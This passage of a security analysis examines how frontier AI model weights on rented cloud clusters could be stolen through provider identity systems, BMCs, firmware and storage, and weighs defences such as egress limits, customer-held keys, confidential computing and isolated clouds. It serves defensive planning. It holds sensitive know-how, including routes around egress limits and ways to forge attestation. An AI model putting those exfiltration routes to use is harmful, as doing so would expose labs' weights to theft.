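| Finding and exploiting an unknown flaw | BMCs, fabric managers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
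| Exploiting exposed credentials | Identity, orchestration | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Code flaw in the access control system | Identity | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Secret that undermines a protocol | Identity, firmware signing | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Services and equipment the lab uses | Firmware, BMCs, orchestration | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Vendors with access to information | Support | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
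| Bribes and cooperation | Support, the lab's own staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social engineering | The lab's own staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

For amateurs and lone professionals (OC1 and OC2), stolen logins are the most promising way into a shared system. Most methods against the provider's side score 1 or 2 for them. For a crime syndicate (OC3), exploiting flaws in baseboard management controllers (BMCs) and bribing support staff become realistic, but breaking the identity service still scores only 2. Scores for firmware channels increase most for the leading states (OC4 and OC5), which have the time and staff to compromise a supplier.

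RAND counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remained, so these scores don't measure the chance of a complete theft. If a theft needed three independent steps that each scored 4, its chance of success would be between 0.6³ and 0.8³, or about 22% to 51%. RAND also assumed only SL1 protections, so the scores are too high for a well-defended lab.

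Repeated attempts raise the chance of success. If each attempt has a 30% chance, at least one of five independent attempts will succeed with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. RAND estimated that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. So a low score for stealing a protocol's secret key is compatible with what happened in Storm-0558.

The scores are also rough. RAND describes them as a "center of mass" of expert opinion, not a calculated average, and most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the methods. The experts agreed more about the weaker attackers than about states.

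Some scores are probably out of date. RAND marked the methods it thought could change very rapidly, including social engineering and attacks specific to AI. It didn't mark the search for unknown flaws, which AI has since made much easier. Moore's 123 findings in a month suggest that the scores of 1 and 2 for amateurs and lone professionals are now too low, at least for BMC firmware.

RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights, the techniques behind AI models, doesn't update these numbers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues present it as an extension of the earlier framework, with 44 attack methods rated by a new group of 20 experts. Those experts considered human and personnel weaknesses highly feasible routes for every class of attacker. That finding may not apply to weights, because an employee can give away an insight in conversation but can't pass on a terabyte of weights that way.

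### How long does it take to copy a terabyte?

A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The minimum copying time is the number of bits divided by the speed of the link:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 100,000,000 bits per second = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

| Link speed | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
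| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds |
| 400 gigabits per second | 20 seconds |

These times assume the thief can use the link's full bandwidth and loses none of it to errors or protocol overhead. A copy at 4 bits per parameter would take half as long.

The time needed to copy the weights depends on the route. A BMC's own network port commonly runs at about 1 gigabit per second, so a thief would need a couple of hours. A Trainium2 server's main link to the rest of AWS runs at 100 gigabits per second, fast enough that the copy could finish before anyone had read the first alert.

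### When do limits on outgoing traffic help?

A lab can slow the theft of model weights by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. At about 3 megabits per second, copying one terabyte would take 30 days, giving the lab that long to notice the theft and block it.

Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind in 2025. It expects them to become tight enough that a thief would find it very hard to finish before being detected, "even if an attacker has compromised our systems significantly otherwise". As part of this work, Anthropic also had to find out where its data was going, which improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions.

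The limit must leave enough bandwidth to serve users. A cluster that sends out a million tokens per second, with about four bytes of text in each, produces 32 megabits per second of legitimate traffic before any formatting. A thief using all of that capacity would need about three days to copy a terabyte, or about 29 days if hiding in a tenth of it. A training cluster doesn't have to send text to users, but it may need to send whole checkpoints to other sites, so its limits would have to depend on the destination as well as the volume.

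The limits fail if an attacker controls the system that enforces them, which on a rented cluster might be the provider's switches or network cards. Someone who controlled the software that configures this equipment could raise the limits and perhaps turn off the alarm. Enforcing the limits in the lab's own operating system wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the provider's control plane can reinstall that system. It is unclear who enforces Anthropic's limits on its rented clusters.

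A thief with a forged identity might also avoid the limit altogether by using the storage service to copy a checkpoint to another account in the same cloud. The data would never pass through the cluster. Storage has to be fast for ordinary work; Anthropic has reported reading from S3 at 5,000 gigabytes per second across its systems, and at that rate a terabyte takes a fifth of a second. The management network is another possible exit if the limit covers only the front-end network. A limit therefore protects the weights only if it covers every route out, including those the lab doesn't run.

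### What have the labs promised?

Anthropic's limits are part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections it activated in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Under one control, an employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. A provider engineer who reinstalled a server through the provider's management systems might never encounter that check.

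The accompanying security report covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, broad untargeted attacks by states, and insiders who have no access to systems that process weights. It excludes insiders who have or can request that access, and states that specifically target Anthropic. The excluded groups include some of the attackers who could most plausibly exploit the provider's firmware and identity systems.

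The report lists attacks on cloud infrastructure providers among the supply chain threats and requires third-party partners to have "equivalent" controls, such as audit logs, protections against insiders and separation between systems. This requirement could cover most of the shared systems in the table, but it doesn't show how Anthropic checks a provider's BMCs or signing keys.

Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, which promised protection against corporate espionage teams. He thought such a team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could extract the weights if an executive ordered it to. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections apply to all the company's deployments, including those in the cloud.

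The dispute then shifted to the meaning of "insider". Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky said the threat Habryka described was outside the policy's scope. He associated the excluded insiders with authorized access to the weights, although the policy refers to access to the systems that process them. A provider engineer with rights over the servers but no permission to read the weights could therefore count as an insider under the policy's wording but not under Karnofsky's. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic did protect against such people.

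Habryka guessed that there was about a 6% chance that one of the three providers would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year. Critics pointed out that the executives would risk prison and enormous damage to their companies. An outsider who breaks into a provider is a more likely threat, and Anthropic's promise clearly covers that threat if the outsider is an ordinary criminal group.

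Anthropic's current policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, is less specific. It keeps the ASL-3 protections as a minimum but has no separate clause on systems that providers run. It recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for models that could automate AI research or replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following that recommendation alone. The policy requires a designated official to review major contracts, which could include those with cloud providers, for consistency with it.

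Anthropic sets out its next steps as public goals rather than firm commitments. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) added goals in October 2026 for the physical security of data centers and for "platform security", both of which the company said matter more as it builds its own data centers and uses more bare-metal servers. It aims to achieve a strong majority of its planned security improvements by July 2027.

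Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs came from a particular set of weights. This could reveal that someone had swapped the weights on a serving cluster, but not that someone had sabotaged training, if the altered weights became the official version. Anthropic had earlier considered studying the use of confidential computing throughout a model's development, but chose other projects.

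OpenAI's first safety framework dates from December 2023. RAND noted in 2024 that voluntary policies of this kind hadn't yet defined concrete security plans, but that comment is too old to show what OpenAI promises now. OpenAI rents computing capacity from several companies, so a promise about its own staff and software would leave out much of what could expose its weights.

Google DeepMind is in a different position because it trains on Google's own chips and infrastructure. Google could make one promise that covers both the lab and the provider. To cover the shared systems, that promise would need to include the staff and software of Google's wider cloud.

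### Is the lab itself the easier target?

Shared systems are arguably not the main problem. A large provider can spread the cost of security specialists, custom chips and constant monitoring over many customers. RAND advises organizations at its lowest security level to rely on existing security products, because products they build themselves are more likely to introduce new flaws. A lab that took over its BMCs and identity service might well run them less securely than AWS or Microsoft does.

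The lab's own employees are also easier to target than its suppliers. RAND gave a lone professional (OC2) a 60–80% chance of success with social engineering, compared with 20–40% for an attack through a supplier's services or equipment. It also noted that a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. For crime syndicates, social engineering still scores higher than any method aimed at a supplier, but leading states score 5 for both social engineering and attacks through suppliers' services.

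RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Anthropic's security report lists employee devices first among six routes of attack. An attacker who takes over a laptop with access to the weights may not need to exploit a flaw in the provider's cloud.

But taking over a laptop is usually only the first step. The thief may still need a second person's approval to reach the weights, whereas an attacker inside the provider's control plane might avoid that check. The two routes also overlap, because a lab administrator's stolen login is often a login to the provider's identity service, whose settings determine how much the thief can do with it.

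A controlled exercise could provide much better evidence. The lab and provider could place a dummy one-terabyte checkpoint on the cluster and give two equally skilled teams the same budget and time to try to steal it. One team would start with an ordinary lab employee's laptop and the other with an ordinary provider engineer's account. The results would show how far each team got, how long it took and who noticed. The outcome of a single exercise would depend heavily on the teams and starting accounts, so the lab and provider would need to repeat it.

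Counting the provider's accounts, programs and signing keys that could reach the weights, even indirectly, would also help. If there were only a few and using each required a second person's approval, the lab's own staff would probably be the weaker point. If hundreds of engineers or a widely used repair program had such access, better laptop security at the lab would leave much of the risk in place.

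## What can a lab take out of the shared estate, and at what cost?

Of the systems a lab shares with its provider, identity systems expose model weights the most, because one forged login can give access to a complete checkpoint. The cheapest way to reduce that risk is to encrypt checkpoints with a key that the provider's login system can't release.

### Customer-held keys

A storage service usually encrypts each file with its own data key, then encrypts the data key with a master key. Whoever controls the master key decides who can read the file. If the lab keeps its master key in the provider's key service, an attacker with a forged administrator login could still decrypt the lab's files.

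AWS also offers an External Key Store, which lets customers keep master keys outside its cloud. AWS then has to send a request to the lab's own key hardware to unlock each data key, and the lab can refuse. But the unlocked data key still passes through AWS, whose software encrypts and decrypts the files. A lab can avoid this by encrypting checkpoints on its own servers before storing them. A thief who copied a checkpoint to another account would then get only unreadable data.

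Encrypting checkpoints takes little processor time. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that one processor core could encrypt nearly 14 gigabytes per second. At that rate, 20 cores would encrypt a one-terabyte checkpoint in about four seconds. The risk to reliability is more serious. If the hardware holding the lab's keys went offline, a restarted job couldn't load its checkpoint, and if the lab lost the keys, it would lose every checkpoint they protect.

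Customer-held keys can stop attackers from stealing stored weights through the provider's storage service or much of its identity system. They don't protect weights in use. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes weights as files that "must be decrypted and deployed in order to be used". Once a server has fetched the key, both the key and the weights are in its memory. Someone who controls the server's BMC, its orchestration software or an agent running on it may be able to reach them there.

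### Confidential computing on accelerators

Confidential computing tries to keep the server's operator out of that memory. NVIDIA has published few details of its design, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how it works on the H100. A lab could use it to release weights as follows:

1. The main processor starts a confidential virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that the provider's software never has.
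2. The GPU checks its own firmware and agrees on a shared secret with the driver inside the virtual machine. The two sides derive the keys for their traffic from this secret.
3. The GPU blocks the rest of the server from most of its memory and nearly all of its control registers.
4. The GPU signs an attestation report with a key derived from a secret in the chip. A verifier compares the report with NVIDIA's reference values.
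5. If the reports from the GPU and the main processor are both sound, the lab's key server sends the virtual machine the key to the weights. The virtual machine decrypts them and sends them to the GPU over the encrypted link.

The weights are unencrypted in the GPU's memory, but access rules in the hardware block the server from reading them there. The design allows for an attacker who may control the host's operating system, send commands to the GPU through the BMC and try to install altered GPU firmware. It therefore addresses several shared systems that customer-held keys leave exposed. It doesn't protect availability, so someone who controls the host can still stop the work.

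Gu and colleagues found some gaps in the protection. They tried to read about 4.2 million register locations from outside the protected area, and 1,042 still returned a value. The purpose of most of these is unknown. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves some of the pointers and labels around them unencrypted. An attacker might use these to infer what the GPU is doing, or to repeat or skip commands.

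None of these gaps exposed weights, but the researchers couldn't inspect the closed NVIDIA software that moves weights to the GPU, so they could only reason that it should encrypt them. Asad and Grunseid provide some support for this. They recorded the server's encryption library decrypting 8.44 gibibytes while 8.25 gibibytes of data left a GPU, so most of the data was evidently encrypted on the way.

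### What does it cost to run?

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the result, but they ran a controlled comparison on one server with eight B200 GPUs, turning confidential computing on and off.

With good settings, serving a model was about 1–3% slower, and training was 10–13% slower. Poor settings made serving 30–40% slower. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX costs $1.25 billion a month. If a contract of that size were used entirely for training, losing 10–13% of the capacity would cost $125 million to $163 million a month.

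Most of the delay comes from communication, since each command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. One test step that sent 181 commands separately took 2.4 times as long with confidential computing on. When the software bundled the commands together, the same step took only 4% longer. In training, the slowdown comes from encrypting the traffic among GPUs. Confidential computing also disables the GPU's detailed timing and profiling tools, because they could leak information. Engineers would find it harder to work out why a training run had slowed down.

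On H100 servers with several GPUs, confidential computing left the NVLink traffic between GPUs unencrypted. The newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt that traffic, and NVIDIA says its still newer Vera Rubin racks extend confidential computing across a whole rack. The performance figures cover only eight GPUs in one server and leave out traffic between servers, so they don't show how much the protection would slow a large training run. They also don't apply to Rainier's Trainium2 chips, where Anthropic depends on AWS's Nitro design to keep AWS's staff out.

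### Physical attacks

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of confidential computing, points out that a cloud provider usually has two roles. The design doesn't depend on the provider running the virtualization software honestly, but it does depend on the provider not physically attacking the running hardware.

In 2025 researchers showed how much depends on that trust. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses a device placed between a server's memory and its motherboard. The device cost less than $1,000 to build, compared with about $170,000 for such equipment in earlier work. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) notes that the attack takes three minutes but also requires control of the operating system's kernel.

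The underlying weakness is that these server processors encrypt memory in a fixed way:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognize repeated values without knowing the key and sometimes work out a secret from the pattern. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM, another attack published in 2025, to the same weakness and notes that a fix requires changes to processor hardware. Intel has indicated that it can't fix current processors with an update.

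Chuang and colleagues took a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date and extracted a key used to authenticate Intel processors' attestation reports. They could then sign false reports. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from another computer's GPU while running their own GPU work without any protection.

If a lab's key server accepted a report from any genuine processor, a thief could extract a key from a machine elsewhere and use it to request the lab's weights without touching the lab's servers. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only listed processors in secure locations. A lab with an accurate inventory could do this, but the list wouldn't stop a technician from attacking one of the listed servers.

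*TEE Anchor* points out that well-guarded data centers are harder to attack this way. But technicians on a large cluster may open several servers every day. Confidential computing therefore mainly reduces the lab's dependence on the provider's remote staff and management software. The lab still has to trust the chipmakers, their firmware and the people in the building.

### A provider's cloud in the customer's building

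AWS AI Factories put AWS's servers in a data center that the customer supplies. AWS (2025) promised "complete separation and operating independence" in its December 2025 announcement, but its answers to customers' questions describe less separation. Customers manage an AI Factory through the ordinary AWS console and the APIs of its parent Region, where it appears beside the Region's other data centers.

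An AI Factory gives the lab its own building and hardware, but not its own control plane or identity service. An outage in the parent Region might therefore stop the lab from launching replacement servers, even if it has spare machines in its building. Only AWS personnel may operate the infrastructure, as in AWS's Regions.

Training and serving stay inside the site unless the customer connects them to services in the Region. The site has a fast version of S3, but a lab that saved its checkpoints to ordinary S3 would send them out of the site. AWS can also add nationality or security clearance requirements for local staff.

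The customer has to provide the land, building and power, and AWS negotiates the price case by case. AWS needs about three to six months to install the equipment once the data center is ready.

### The European Sovereign Cloud

AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026. Unlike an AI Factory, it has its own accounts, billing and identity system. It also has its own domain name service and root certificate authority. According to AWS's *Design approach*, written before the launch, accounts from the main AWS cloud can't configure anything in it. A forged login for the main cloud presumably wouldn't work there, so this design removes the shared system that most exposes model weights.

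In *AWS unveils new sovereign controls and governance structure*, Amazon promises that its sovereign cloud can keep running indefinitely without a connection to the rest of AWS, and that the cloud's European staff will have a copy of the source code. According to DIGIT, AWS also expects the cloud to keep operating if the United States restricts software exports.

The AWS European Sovereign Cloud still gets its software from AWS's global teams, so malicious code in a release could reach both it and the main AWS cloud unless the European staff caught it first. The firmware probably comes through the same suppliers. Some operational data leaves the EU to help AWS monitor performance and security, and European staff can consult specialists elsewhere. One critic quoted by InfoQ (2026) asked what would prevent a remote shutdown, and whether the cloud depended on licenses or updates that someone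 outside the EU could revoke. Techzine's *Is the AWS European Sovereign Cloud sovereign enough* notes that Amazon remains the ultimate owner.

A copy of the source code would help the staff maintain the cloud in an emergency, but reviewing every update for hidden malicious code is much harder. The same mistake can also affect separate clouds, as when Microsoft's government and China clouds failed because the company had configured their keys the same way.

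AWS put its investment at €7.8 billion, which includes buildings, jobs and training as well as the separate systems. That is less than Anthropic would pay SpaceX in a year, so a separate control plane for one very large customer seems financially possible. The lab would still lose speed and flexibility, because it would need separate accounts and permissions and couldn't move work as freely between that cluster and its other AWS capacity.

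### Government regions without an outside connection

AWS calls a cloud with its own separate accounts and identities a "partition". The Cloud Security Alliance's *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud* lists partitions for China, US government customers (GovCloud) and US intelligence agencies. GovCloud has internet access, but AWS built its regions for secret and top-secret work to run without it.

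An air-gapped region, which has no connection to outside networks, blocks remote attacks through the provider's ordinary control plane and login system. New software and firmware must still enter, usually through a controlled transfer, and the provider's cleared staff still run the servers.

The checks on each transfer also delay urgent fixes, though an isolated server gives an outside attacker fewer chances to exploit a flaw. This arrangement might suit a training cluster, but a cluster that serves a chatbot to the public needs an outside connection, so the lab would have to copy the weights to somewhere less isolated.

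### Bare-metal servers and lab-owned sites

On a bare-metal server, the lab can choose the operating system and the agents that run on it, but the provider normally keeps control of the BMC. A lab that wants that control has to negotiate for it or own the servers.

A lab with that control could put its BMCs on a separate management network, issue its own logins and decide when to install firmware. An intruder in the provider's cloud would then have no existing route to the BMCs. If the lab also ran its own identity, storage and orchestration systems, it would remove most of what it shares with the provider. It would still depend on the companies that write and sign the firmware, and perhaps on a contractor's technicians.

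The lab would then have to handle firmware updates itself. After a disclosure like the EDK II network-boot flaw, it would need to get a separate update for each server model, test it and install it across the cluster. A large cloud provider already has teams for this and often learns of flaws before the public does. If the lab patched more slowly than the provider, taking control of its servers could make them less secure.

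Monitoring would take more people. Keeping one security post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees before holidays and illness. Their salaries would be tiny compared with the cost of the chips, but the lab would have more trouble finding people who understand BMC firmware. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up with the data in an AI cluster, and that lost computing time makes it harder to decide whether to shut systems down after an intrusion. At a cost of $1.25 billion a month, one hour of downtime wastes about $1.7 million.

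The largest labs seem to be building some of this expertise. In its job advertisement *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security*, OpenAI asks for experience securing data centers "from construction to multi-tenant use". But OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* describes Stargate as a group of partners that includes specialists in cloud infrastructure and operations, so a site built for OpenAI could still have another company's staff on its management network.

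### Proposals for the highest security level

OpenAI's 2024 outline was an early public attempt by a lab to define what it needed from its providers. It proposed six measures:

- trusted computing for accelerators
- isolation of networks and tenants
- stronger physical and operational security
- audits designed for AI
- AI tools for cyber defense
- backup protections and continued research

The isolation measure covers much of the shared estate. OpenAI wanted weights kept away from unauthorized cloud engineers and data center technicians, and from attackers using their credentials. It also called for the most sensitive systems to work offline and for their management networks to be carefully isolated. The outline set goals but included no deadlines or pass-or-fail tests for providers.

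The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025, is turning similar ideas into detailed requirements. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to its draft standard. The group wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to.

Thiergart and colleagues would put every system with direct access to the most sensitive weights in a "Weight Enclave" inside an already isolated network. Each enclave would have to be in one building and run only tested, signed code. Engineers couldn't write and run code interactively there. A physical limit on outgoing data would prevent theft even if an attacker got past the other defenses.

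Suppose the limit had to hold back a one-terabyte model for a year:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 31,536,000 seconds = about 254,000 bits per second

At four bytes of text per token, that allows about 8,000 tokens per second. This might be enough for a model that does research inside the lab, the draft's main use case, but it is far too little for a popular public service. The draft suggests removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave.

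The limit would also make it hard to train one model across several sites, which Microsoft designed Fairwater to do. Any transfer above the limit would have to use encrypted physical media. The draft mentions carrying training updates between sites once a day, but calls the idea speculative. It also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

Some parts of these proposals exist, but public sources don't show that anyone has combined them into an SL5 training site.

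| Measure | What exists |
|---|---|
| Accelerators that prove their identity before receiving weights | NVIDIA sells them, but on Blackwell the isolation depends partly on the main processor |
| Encrypted links among accelerators | Available within Blackwell servers |
| Accelerators that resist physical attack | Commercial designs exclude such attacks |
| Limits on outgoing data | Anthropic has preliminary limits; it is unclear whether hardware enforces them |
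| A network with no outside connection | Governments have them; use for frontier training is unknown |
| A security standard for AI data centers | In development |

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report that drew on 21 experts, found no security standard specific to AI data centers and recommended developing one in phases. The agenda for NIST's July 2026 workshop includes a framework for such a standard. The Institute for Progress's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national effort to reach that level, partly because AI will increasingly help less capable attackers.

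### Questions for a provider

A lab doesn't have to wait for SL5 to find out how separate its cluster is. AWS already commits to independent audits of the European Sovereign Cloud's controls, including whether they work in practice, and will give customers the reports. AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes these commitments. A lab could ask for a similar audit of its own cluster, along with answers to these questions:

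| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which people and programs can restart, reinstall or update our servers? | A complete permissions list, followed by a supervised attempt from an account that isn't on it |
| Would a login from your wider cloud work on our cluster? | A list of the signing keys the cluster trusts, and a test with a valid token from another tenant |
| Can we replace failed servers if the cluster loses contact with your cloud? | A drill lasting at least a day, with a record of everything that stopped working |
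| Could you send our servers firmware that no other customer receives? | Signed measurements from our BMCs and accelerators, checked against a public log of approved versions |
| Which machines can obtain the key to our weights? | An inventory of chip identities, and a failed key request from a genuine machine that isn't listed |
| Who can open our servers, and who watches them? | Site access records matched to repair tickets, plus unannounced inspections |
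| Who can turn off the limits on outgoing data? | An attempt to move a dummy checkpoint out by every network and storage route, using a provider engineer's account |
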